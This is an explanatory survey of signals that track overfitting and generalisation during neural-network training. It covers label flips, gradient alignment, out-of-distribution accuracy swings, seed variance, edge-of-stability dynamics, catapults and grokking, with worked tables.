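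Forouzesh and Thiran also compared disparity with other signals, including the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average gradient with its variation across examples, and optimisation variance, which measures how much one update's effect depends on the mini-batch. In the first MNIST experiment, stopping based on these two signals gave test errors of 35.7% and 34.4% respectively, worse than not stopping at all. Both signals also did worse than not stopping in all four settings they tried, two of which had no label noise. But they applied their own five-change rule to both signals, and a different rule might have worked better.

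Plain gradient variance is mathematically close to disparity and worked exactly as well for deciding when to stop training. Disparity followed test loss more closely than gradient variance in seven of eight settings, but its correlation with test loss ranged from 0.19 to 0.98. In one run with the Adam optimiser, disparity began to fall after about 20 epochs while test loss kept rising, so, as with flips, a low value late in a run can be misleading.

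### Alignment between gradients and weights

Gradient-Weight Alignment (GWA) is a more recent signal, from Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*. For each training example, it compares the direction in which that example would move the weights with the direction in which the weights already point:

alignment = (−gradient · weights) ÷ (‖gradient‖ × ‖weights‖)

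This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if the example pushes the weights further the way they already point, 0 if it pushes at a right angle, and −1 if it pushes straight back. Earlier theory had shown that when a network can classify its data perfectly, the weights settle into a fixed direction and the gradients line up with it. Hölzl and colleagues expected poor alignment to be a sign of wrong labels or memorisation, and then combined the scores of all the examples:

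GWA = average alignment ÷ (excess kurtosis + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values, and is zero for a normal distribution. An average alignment of 0.06 would give a GWA of 0.05 at an excess kurtosis of zero, but only 0.02 at 1.8. A few examples with extreme alignment can therefore lower the GWA considerably.

GWA uses only the last layer of the network, whose gradients take little compute to calculate during ordinary training. On ImageNet it added about 2.5 seconds to each epoch, compared with 16 seconds for evaluating a validation set of 1% of the data. It also scores each example. On CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling mistakes, nearly all the negatively aligned examples that Hölzl and colleagues showed were mislabelled.

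For early stopping, they ignored the first 10% of training and kept the checkpoint with the highest GWA. They compared this with validation sets, Label Wave and gradient disparity, using a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. This is a selection of their test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Network and data | 10% validation | 1% validation | Label Wave | Disparity | GWA |
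|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.00 | 79.22 | 81.57 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10-N, 17% noise | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.02 | 74.66 | 75.70 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.02 | 67.22 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.84 | 89.25 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10-N, 17% noise | 82.30 | 83.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.23 | 71.23 | 71.25 |

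GWA beat the 10% validation set in five of these six rows, but the 1% set beat GWA in four. The differences are mostly small, and GWA again had more training data. When Hölzl and colleagues gave GWA and the 10% validation set the same amount of training data, validation won all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.35 points. So GWA's lead over the 10% set came from the extra data. Developers still benefit from that extra data, but they can get most of the benefit by using a 1% validation set.

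GWA was more dependable than the two older signals. Stopping after five rises in gradient disparity consistently ended training too early, while the rule requiring five rises in a row usually didn't trigger at all. Label Wave failed to detect overfitting on CIFAR-10-N with 40% wrong labels, although Yuan and colleagues had used it to come within 0.25 points of the best test accuracy on that dataset.

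The learning rate may explain this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues kept it constant in their basic setup, while Hölzl and colleagues lowered it gradually on CIFAR-10. Smaller steps change fewer predictions, which could hide the rise in flips that Label Wave depends on. Neither group tested this directly. If this explanation is right, Label Wave would be least reliable with the decreasing learning rates that many developers use.

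A rising GWA is not proof of generalisation. When Hölzl and colleagues made all the CIFAR-10 labels random, so that the network could learn only by memorising, GWA still rose sharply before falling again. When they fine-tuned an image model that already had useful features, GWA dipped before it rose, so they had to change the stopping rule to look for the highest value after the dip.

The stopping rule also uses hindsight, because nobody can identify a run's highest GWA until the run is over. All the models trained for a fixed number of steps, so GWA, as tested, is a good way to choose among saved checkpoints but did not shorten training. Using it to stop a run early would require a patience setting, which could cause the same trouble as the rules for gradient disparity.

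### Fine-tuning language models

Flip counts are awkward to use with language models. Fine-tuning often takes only a few epochs, and three epochs give two counts, which are too few to find a minimum and confirm it. Hölzl and colleagues left text data to future work.

Theory gives a reason to stop training early but no warning sign to show when. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) includes an error term that never shrinks as epochs are added, which favours short runs. But the paper's optimal stopping time cannot be computed directly in practice.

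Most of the newer practical rules stop training once it becomes stable. *GradES* (2025) freezes each weight matrix in a model when its gradients have almost stopped changing. It reports that training was 1.57 to 7.22 times faster and average accuracy on language tasks was 1.2% higher, and it attributes the accuracy gain to less overfitting. *TopoTuner* (2026) stops training when the structure of selected weight matrices changes little, on average, from one epoch to the next.

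This is nearly the opposite of Label Wave, which stops training when fluctuation grows. A rule like TopoTuner's would keep training a model that was still changing because it was memorising. By the time the changes settle and trigger the rule, the model may already have memorised the data, as it has in the last of Label Wave's three stages.

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a signal that crosses zero once a small language model's ranking of the right word against its near-synonyms has settled. Stopping when the signal had crossed zero for every test sentence used about 30% less computing than waiting for the validation loss to level off, and the model ranked the words just as well. The extra epochs changed only the model's confidence. This result is useful for saving money but is weak evidence about memorisation, because the later epochs did not make the rankings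 worse.

### Does the signal come before the damage?

The clearest timings come from Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network on MNIST with different shares of wrong labels and recorded when it began to predict those wrong labels. They also tested a signal called statistical complexity, which is low when a prediction is either an even guess or completely confident, and high in between. These are averages over ten runs:

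| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when 10% memorised | Epoch when complexity peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 19.8 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 31.8 |

Test accuracy peaked five to eight epochs before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. An alarm set to go off at that level of memorisation would therefore come after the best checkpoint. Complexity peaked close to the best checkpoint at the two lower noise levels, but about 16 and 29 epochs after it at the two higher ones. When the wrong labels followed a pattern, with each class mislabelled only as the next, complexity peaked within the first two epochs. A developer who does not know how noisy the labels are could not tell which of these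 cases applied.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes a similar order of events in theory and on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their wrong labels, falls at first and only later rises to 100%. The early fall would be a useful marker, but detecting it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

Label Wave and gradient disparity do better than a direct measure of memorisation because they respond to the disturbance that comes with it. Even so, both change at about the time test error starts to rise, rather than before it. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the flip count was lowest at about the same epoch as test error, and the patience rule then delayed the alarm by at least p more counts. Forouzesh and Thiran found that disparity began to rise when training loss and test loss began to separate, and their rules then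 required five increases before giving a signal.

The lead time is therefore about zero at best, and usually negative once the delay for confirmation is included. A late alarm can still be useful if the developer has saved checkpoints, but mainly when they have no reliably labelled examples to validate on, because even a small set would probably show the same turning point at about the same time.

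## Does out-of-distribution accuracy that swings during training reveal an unsettled rule?

A clean validation set would expose memorisation too, but not a shortcut such as telling stars from moons by their position. If a network switched between a shortcut and the intended rule during training, though, its accuracy on OOD data would rise and fall.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found swings in out-of-distribution accuracy during training in small language models learning a piece of English grammar.

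### Two rules for one task

The task is question formation, which turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two different rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

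The linear and hierarchical rules move different words to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "does", and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

All the questions in the training data and the ID test set were ambiguous, so a model could get every one right with either rule. The OOD test set contained only sentences for which the two rules give different results. A model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

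In the rest of the training data, the model only had to repeat a statement. Copying a sentence does not reveal how to turn it into a question, so these statements could include centre-embedded sentences, such as the one about the singing unicorn, where a clause separates the subject from its verb. In right-branching sentences, such as the one about the dogs, the extra clause comes at the end. To predict the next word in a centre-embedded sentence, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject, and this affected which rule it used for questions.

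Qin and colleagues trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000. They ran each main experiment with 50 random seeds.

### Which runs swing?

Every run reached 100% accuracy on the ID test set, and the training loss was smooth and similar across seeds. On the original version of the dataset, OOD accuracy fell to 0% in every run at about the time the training loss levelled off, so all the models began with the linear rule. Some then moved steadily towards the hierarchical rule. In others, OOD accuracy swung widely, sometimes until the end of training. The learning rate was falling all this time, so large steps probably don't fully explain the swings.

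The copied statements largely determined which rule the model learned. Most seeds learned the hierarchical rule when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, but none did when all were right-branching or when there were no copied statements. Making just 1% of the statements right-branching sharply lowered the chance of learning that rule.

Qin and colleagues then compared five mixtures of the two kinds of statement. In every mixture, the runs with stable OOD accuracy ended near 100% or 0%. Runs that swung more tended to end in between. With 10% right-branching statements, some seeds settled on the right rule, some on the wrong one, and others never settled.

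They measured the swings by total variation. Three invented runs with four checkpoints each show how it behaves:

| Run | OOD accuracy | Size of each change | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Settling on the right rule | 0.1, 0.6, 0.95, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Settling on the wrong rule | 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.007 |

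The most stable run fails completely. An alarm set at 0.2 would miss it and flag the other two, including the one that ends with a perfect score.

More checkpoints would solve half of this problem. Qin and colleagues had about 150 per run, so a single climb from 0 to 1 adds less than 0.01 to the total variation. With that many checkpoints, the measure can separate runs that keep swinging from runs that have settled. It still can't show whether a run has settled on the right rule, because low total variation suggests only that the run has committed to some rule.

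### What diverse data does

The variety of sentence structures also affected stability. A syntax tree is a diagram of how the words in a sentence group into phrases, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. Qin and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed, used only centre-embedded statements for copying, and varied the number of distinct trees among them.

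With fewer than five trees, training was stable because the models memorised particular structures. With about 5 to 20 trees, out-of-distribution accuracy swung during training. With 50 or more, training was stable again, and the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

The memorising models are an exception to the pattern of stable runs ending near 100% or 0%, and they suggest that a stable run may have learned neither rule. Models trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to OOD sentences with the same or a similar structure, but their accuracy on very different structures was about 25%, roughly what guessing would give.

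In another experiment, 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, and Qin and colleagues varied the number of trees only among the remaining 1%. Training again went from stable to unstable to stable as the number of trees grew, but this time the models with the most diverse data consistently learned the linear rule, which is the wrong one.

So a developer whose runs swing probably needs data that are varied enough to make memorisation impractical and that also favour the intended rule. The most direct fix would be to add examples on which the two rules give different answers, such as stars in the corners where only moons had appeared. Qin and colleagues deliberately kept such examples out of the training data, and their results show that indirect evidence from a related task can sometimes be enough to favour the intended rule.

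They found similar results on a second task, which was to change a verb from past to present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the correct form is "smiles", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gives "smile". As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%, most seeds came to learn the correct rule. Total variation was related to final accuracy much as it was on the first task.

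Qin and colleagues did not change the data during any of these runs, so their results don't show whether swings in accuracy would appear early enough for changing the data to help. They also did not use early swings to predict the final outcome, since they calculated total variation over the whole run, including the end.

Early prediction could be difficult even on this task. On the original data, every run went through a period at 0%, so a run that would later learn the right rule looked the same as one that never would. (The late change of rule is a relative of grokking.)

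### Seeds that differ only on OOD data

Large differences between seeds also appear on less artificial data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Only the order of the data and the initial weights of the final classifier varied between runs.

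All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on in-distribution data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will wrongly label this pair as an entailment. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

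Comparing the models' answers on ID data would have given little hint of this, because any two models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. Models with low inconsistency on ordinary test data, which Johnson and Zhang linked to a small generalisation gap, can therefore still behave very differently on OOD data.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for traces of these differences in the weights of the same models. They took two models, mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured the ID loss of each mixture:

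barrier = loss of the mixture − the same mixture of the two models' losses

If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier there is 0.3. Juneja and colleagues grouped models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them.

The models fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between them. A model's group predicted its performance on the swapped sentences much better than sharpness did. But neither group was good at every test. Models that did well on a different test, about clauses inside longer sentences, tended to be in the group that relied on shared words.

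The groups also formed during training. On a paraphrase task, models well inside one group moved further into it as fine-tuning went on, while some near the boundary crossed it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to predict a model's final strategy early. The calculation needs no OOD data, but it needs many runs for comparison, and a developer would still have to test a few models on OOD data to find out what each group had learned.

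*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that seeds also split into groups in arithmetic. At many model sizes, models trained on addition fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group when tested on longer sums.

Training looks more uniform in pretrained language models, where Van der Wal and colleagues found that it generally followed a very similar course across 50 runs. However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which studies the same family of models, finds that some abilities appear suddenly and at random, when a model learns the attention patterns a task requires. Averages can hide such differences between runs. For example, Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

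### Do larger models switch between rules?

The closest parallel in a large model comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one test, the prompt contains simple arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. As in question formation, the examples fit two rules, and the model's answer to the test problem shows which one it followed.

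OLMo3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% on this kind of test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over this period.

Wen and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the swings. The swings remained when they measured the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct answers. One extra training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a very large learning rate, so the swings were not just noise from one step to the next. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

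Their explanation resembles that of Qin and colleagues. They think that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. They also report that selecting the pretraining data can reduce the swings, which supports the idea that the data plays a role.

Swings in accuracy were often a sign of the more capable model. On a letter-counting test, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 stayed near 0% throughout training because it kept copying the pattern in the examples. The larger version solved such tests more often but sometimes stopped solving them. An alarm based on total variation would therefore flag the larger model but not the smaller one.

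Accuracy also swung at different times on different datasets. A checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another that posed the same kind of choice, although results across datasets were more closely related in larger models.

Differences between checkpoints can still matter after further training. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well across their tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the better one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 29.8%. After general training, the better one resisted 53% of attempts to draw out harmful answers by writing the start of the reply, compared with 21% for the other. The better checkpoint was the earlier of the two, and it also beat the final pretraining checkpoint. This is useful for choosing a checkpoint, but Wen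 and colleagues chose theirs by how high the scores were, not by how much they swung.

Small swings on ordinary benchmarks are too common to be a warning. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked seven models, ranging from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, on nine kinds of task. Scores kept fluctuating on every kind of task except machine translation. Total variation over the last fifth of the checkpoints did not consistently fall as the models got bigger.

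In the 13-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation over those checkpoints was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions but 0.6 for the overall score. Many individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made the scores steadier and usually a little higher. These fluctuations are much smaller than the drop from 81% to 0% in Wen and colleagues' test, and they could occur without two competing rules.

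Fine-tuning also gives mixed results. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models on up to 128 sentence pairs and tested them on seven OOD datasets. OOD accuracy swung a great deal during training for OPT 30B, the older of the two largest models, but not for OLMo2 32B.

The steadier model was not always better. After training on the SNLI dataset, OLMo2 scored 69.6% on PAWS, which tests whether a model detects changes in word order, while OPT scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. On SciTail, a set of science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 scored 60.7%.

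Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether a checkpoint that did unusually well on one OOD dataset, given its ID accuracy, did unusually well on the others. Sometimes it did, and sometimes it did unusually badly, depending on the model and the pair of datasets. Swings on one OOD test set are therefore a poor guide to behaviour on another.

### Warnings without labelled OOD data

A developer needs correctly labelled OOD examples to calculate the total variation of OOD accuracy, and can use the same examples to check the accuracy itself. A score of 0.02 on the sentences about the unicorn already shows the failure. The swings add information only in a case like the first invented run, where the last checkpoint scored 0.9 and a developer who tested only that checkpoint would think the model had settled.

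The labels are not essential. Nishida and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers changed from one checkpoint to the next, without using the correct answers. They did this on standard benchmarks, but a developer could do the same with unlabelled OOD examples. The developer would still need examples on which the rules disagree, and would usually have to suspect the shortcut already to find them. A model that was always wrong in the same way would also look stable.

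A marker that uses only ID data would avoid this problem. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for one in 79 question-formation models trained the same way as Qin and colleagues'. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each earlier word. Their marker was a head in the first three layers that consistently gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question.

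Li and colleagues used the presence of such a head to predict success, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. If its absence counts as a warning, their results imply these numbers:

| | OOD accuracy of 50% or less | OOD accuracy above 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such head (warning) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Head present (no warning) | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| Total | 26 | 53 | 79 |

The warning would catch 12 of the 26 failing models and raise 8 false alarms. That is better than chance, and impressive for a measurement that uses only sentences every model gets right, but it would miss more than half of the failures.

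The marker did somewhat better on a second task, checking strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a rule that counts brackets and one that checks whether they are properly nested. Li and colleagues tested predictions on models whose training settings had been left out of the fit. Predictions based on the corresponding attention heads had a ROC-AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for predictions based on the settings alone.

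The head seems to be a symptom rather than a cause, because the question-formation models' OOD behaviour hardly changed when Li and colleagues made the head spread its attention evenly. A developer could use the head to spot a problem but probably not to fix one, and would need to know what the right rule looks like inside the network. Li and colleagues also tried general attention statistics, which don't require this knowledge. These reached a ROC-AUC of 0.72 on question formation, close to the head's 0.76, but fitting that predictor required other models whose OOD behaviour was already known.

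Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. These networks represent each picture as a long list of numbers, and the pictures of one class form a cloud of points. The paper's first marker, effective dimension, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads, giving more weight to points that matter for separating the classes. The second, effective utility, is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than it needs to. They expected low values to mean that the network had specialised too narrowly in its training classes.

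Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. To test OOD performance, they kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. Their ICLR poster gives the correlations with OOD performance for five kinds of network, which range from 0.68 to 0.95 for effective dimension and from 0.12 to 0.76 for ID accuracy.

Chou and colleagues then took 20 kinds of network that can be downloaded in two versions, the newer of which always has higher ID accuracy. They used the markers to predict which version would do better on nine other image datasets. The markers gave a clear prediction in 126 comparisons, and 92 of those predictions (73%) were correct. Choosing the version with the higher ID accuracy was correct only 37% of the time. That figure matches 67 of the 180 comparisons across all 20 networks, so the 73% and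 the 37% probably cover different sets of cases. The markers did poorly on the three vision transformers, with correct predictions in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

These tests involved new classes and a newly trained final layer. The pneumonia detector that relied on the metal token had a different problem: its classes stayed the same while the pictures changed. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes and corrupted the pictures with noise or blocky pixels, ID accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with their markers did not hold.

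Neither group tested its marker as an early warning. Li and colleagues made their predictions from models that had finished training on question formation, and Chou and colleagues compared networks that had already fitted their training data. Chou and colleagues suggest using their markers for early stopping, but untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise poorly. A high value early in a run could therefore just mean that the network has not learned much yet.

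## When does instability accompany better generalisation?

In one test by Wen and colleagues, the larger version of OLMo3 fluctuated in accuracy, while the smaller version was consistently wrong. Instability also accompanies better learning in several other settings, and in some of them a developer who stops training at the first sign of instability misses the better model. The simplest cause of instability is a learning rate that is large relative to the curvature of the loss.

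### The edge of stability

Suppose a model has a single weight, x, and its loss is ½ax². The number a is the curvature, which is large if the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum at x = 0. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − ηa) × x

If a is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and x shrinks towards zero. If a is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a curvature of 20 with learning rates of 0.09 and 0.11, for which 2/η is 22.2 and 18.2. From x = 1, the first steps are:

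| Step | x, η = 0.09 | Loss, η = 0.09 | x, η = 0.11 | Loss, η = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 6.4 | −1.2 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 4.1 | 1.44 | 20.7 |
| 3 | −0.51 | 2.6 | −1.73 | 29.9 |

A network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean only the curvature in the most curved direction. If a network's loss behaved like ½ax², training would diverge once the sharpness passed 2/η.

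They trained networks using all the data at every step instead of mini-batches, which removes the usual noise. Sharpness tended to rise throughout training. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. At ordinary learning rates, it rose only to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. They named this state the edge of stability.

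One of their networks had a learning rate of 0.01, so its threshold was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time. The loss kept falling at first, spiked after about 215 steps and then went on falling unevenly. Unlike the loss ½ax², which has the same curvature everywhere, a network's loss changes curvature as the weights move, and at the edge of stability the oscillations seem to keep that curvature from rising further.

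A small enough learning rate avoids the instability but slows training. In one comparison, stable training took 3,700 steps and unstable training took 1,000. In *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) present a proof of a similar trade-off for logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. On some datasets, a run whose loss falls at every step can't get the loss below roughly 1/T in T steps. With a much larger learning rate, the loss can fluctuate for up to half the run and still end near 1/T².

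These results concern the speed of training, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness affects generalisation. But the results rule out the simplest warning sign, an uneven training loss, because that is normal in an efficient run.

### Catapults

A larger overshoot can throw the weights into a flatter region, where the same learning rate is no longer too large. Researchers call this a catapult. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study a network simple enough to follow by hand. It has n hidden units, and its output μ should be zero. For a single training example with an input of 1, each step changes the output and the curvature λ as follows:

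new μ = (1 − ηλ + η²μ²/n) × μ

new λ = λ − (ημ²/n) × (4 − ηλ)

While μ is small, the terms with μ² hardly matter, and the output grows whenever λ is above 2/η, as in the model with one weight. Once μ is large, the second equation pulls the curvature down. As an invented example, take η = 1, n = 100, a starting output of 1 and a starting curvature of 3, which is above the threshold of 2:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
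|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (½μ²) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 24.4 | 41.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Curvature | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 2.20 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The loss rises by a factor of about 80, and three steps later it is below its starting value. If the curvature had started above 4/η, it would have grown under the second equation and the run would have diverged.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catapults in SGD* that many loss spikes in ordinary mini-batch training are catapults. Each mini-batch has its own curvature, and therefore its own critical learning rate. In three kinds of network trained on a few CIFAR-10 images, the learning rate exceeded the current batch's critical rate in 95 to 97% of the steps at which the training loss rose. The spikes were almost entirely in one direction, and the loss in the remaining directions kept falling, which explains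 why the total loss recovered within a few steps.

Small batches differ more from one another, so more of them exceed the limit and training has more spikes. Zhu and colleagues found that test performance improved at the same time. They also measured feature alignment, which compares the input directions that most affect the network's output with those that matter in the true function. A perfect match scores 1. On an artificial dataset of 2,000 examples, they got these results:

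| Batch size | Test loss | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (all the data) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Small batches also make training noisier, so the spikes themselves may not be what helps. When Zhu and colleagues made the learning rate 20 times smaller, too small to cause catapults, batch size hardly affected test performance. They also trained without mini-batches and repeatedly raised the learning rate to cause catapults. Test error fell as the number of catapults grew, so mini-batch noise can't be the only explanation, but the benefit could still come from the higher learning rate. Catapults did not help when the true function depended on every input direction, presumably because the network then had no irrelevant directions to ignore.

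Gess and Heydecker worked out when such spikes are certain and when they are only possible. Suppose their network has two training examples, drawn equally often, and a step on one multiplies the size of the output by 1.5 while a step on the other multiplies it by 0.8. A typical pair of steps multiplies the output by 1.2, so a spike is certain. If the second factor is 0.5 instead, a typical pair multiplies the output by 0.75, and a spike happens only after an unlucky series of draws. The output still has a little under a one in ten chance of growing tenfold. Two runs with the same settings can therefore differ in whether they spike.

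They also proved that a large fall in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely in this model. A method that suppressed every spike would therefore leave the network in a sharp region. The model cannot show whether that is bad for generalisation, because the correct output is always zero.

### Do flat minima generalise better?

Catapults lead to flatter regions of the loss, so they should improve generalisation if flat minima (low points of the loss with little curvature) generalise better. Researchers have argued about whether flat minima do since the 1990s, and Wu and colleagues set out evidence on both sides.

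The best evidence that instability can accompany better generalisation comes from fitting a curve to noisy points. In one example, a network with 1,000 hidden units had to fit 30 points, and only the learning rate discouraged it from passing through all of them. Larger learning rates produced curves with fewer bends. In theory, gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only at minima where the sharpness is at most about 2/η, and the limit on the curve's total bending at these minima tightens as η grows. Passing through every noisy point takes a lot of bending, so those solutions are sharp and gradient descent cannot stay at them.

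In this setting, the condition that destabilises training also prevents the network from memorising noise. But too large a learning rate smooths away real features of the data, and near the edges of the data the network's function can bend almost without limit.

The argument fails for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. A classifier can lower this loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, which also flattens the loss around it. Wu and colleagues describe a network that fits every training label, including wrong ones, and whose loss can be made arbitrarily flat. Cohen and colleagues had also seen sharpness fall at the end of training with this loss, for the same reason.

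Flatness also helps generalisation less when the inputs have many dimensions, because a hidden unit can then easily respond to only one training point at the edge of the data. Weight decay prevents this. Large steps may harm performance on out-of-distribution data. They can shift hidden units so that no training input activates them. These units stop learning, but unfamiliar inputs may still activate them.

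Flatness therefore seems to improve generalisation in some problems but not all. This fits Johnson and Zhang's results, in which sharpness was usually a worse predictor of the generalisation gap than disagreement between runs.

### Grokking and double descent

In grokking, a training run looks like a failure for most of its length. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (modulo 97, 90 + 10 = 3). In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues trained a similar network on modular division. It had high training accuracy by about step 300, but its validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

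Meanwhile, the validation loss fell, rose and then fell rapidly to near zero. When test error or test loss does this over the course of training, researchers call it epoch-wise double descent. The initial fall and rise look just like ordinary overfitting, so early stopping would return the checkpoint from the first low point, when the network could not yet do division on new numbers. To get the better model, the developer would need to set a patience of tens of thousands of steps, even though the network had fitted its training data in a few hundred.

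Validation accuracy was less misleading than validation loss, since it stayed low throughout the rise in loss. When a network grows more confident in answers that were already wrong, its loss rises but it makes no more errors. A rising validation loss is therefore weaker evidence of damage if accuracy is not falling.

Waiting for a second descent is still risky. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with wrong labels, test accuracy peaked early and ended far lower.

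### Slingshots

Thilak and colleagues noticed that training went through regular cycles of instability long after the network had fitted its training data. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grew quickly, the training loss spiked, and the weights then stopped growing for a while. They called each cycle a slingshot. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, grokking happened almost only when slingshots began.

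They could also prevent slingshots by raising ε, a small constant that the Adam optimiser adds to avoid dividing by zero. At the highest value they tried, the network had no slingshots and had still not generalised after 500,000 steps. For several years this was some of the best evidence that instability can help a network generalise.

Work from 2026 traces the spikes to rounding errors. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that calculating only the loss at higher precision eliminated the spikes. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed them by rewriting the formula for the loss.

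The error appears when the network is extremely confident. If the score for the correct label exceeds the combined score for the others by m, that label's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At the usual 32-bit precision, the computer rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The gradient for the correct label then becomes zero, but the tiny gradients for the wrong labels remain.

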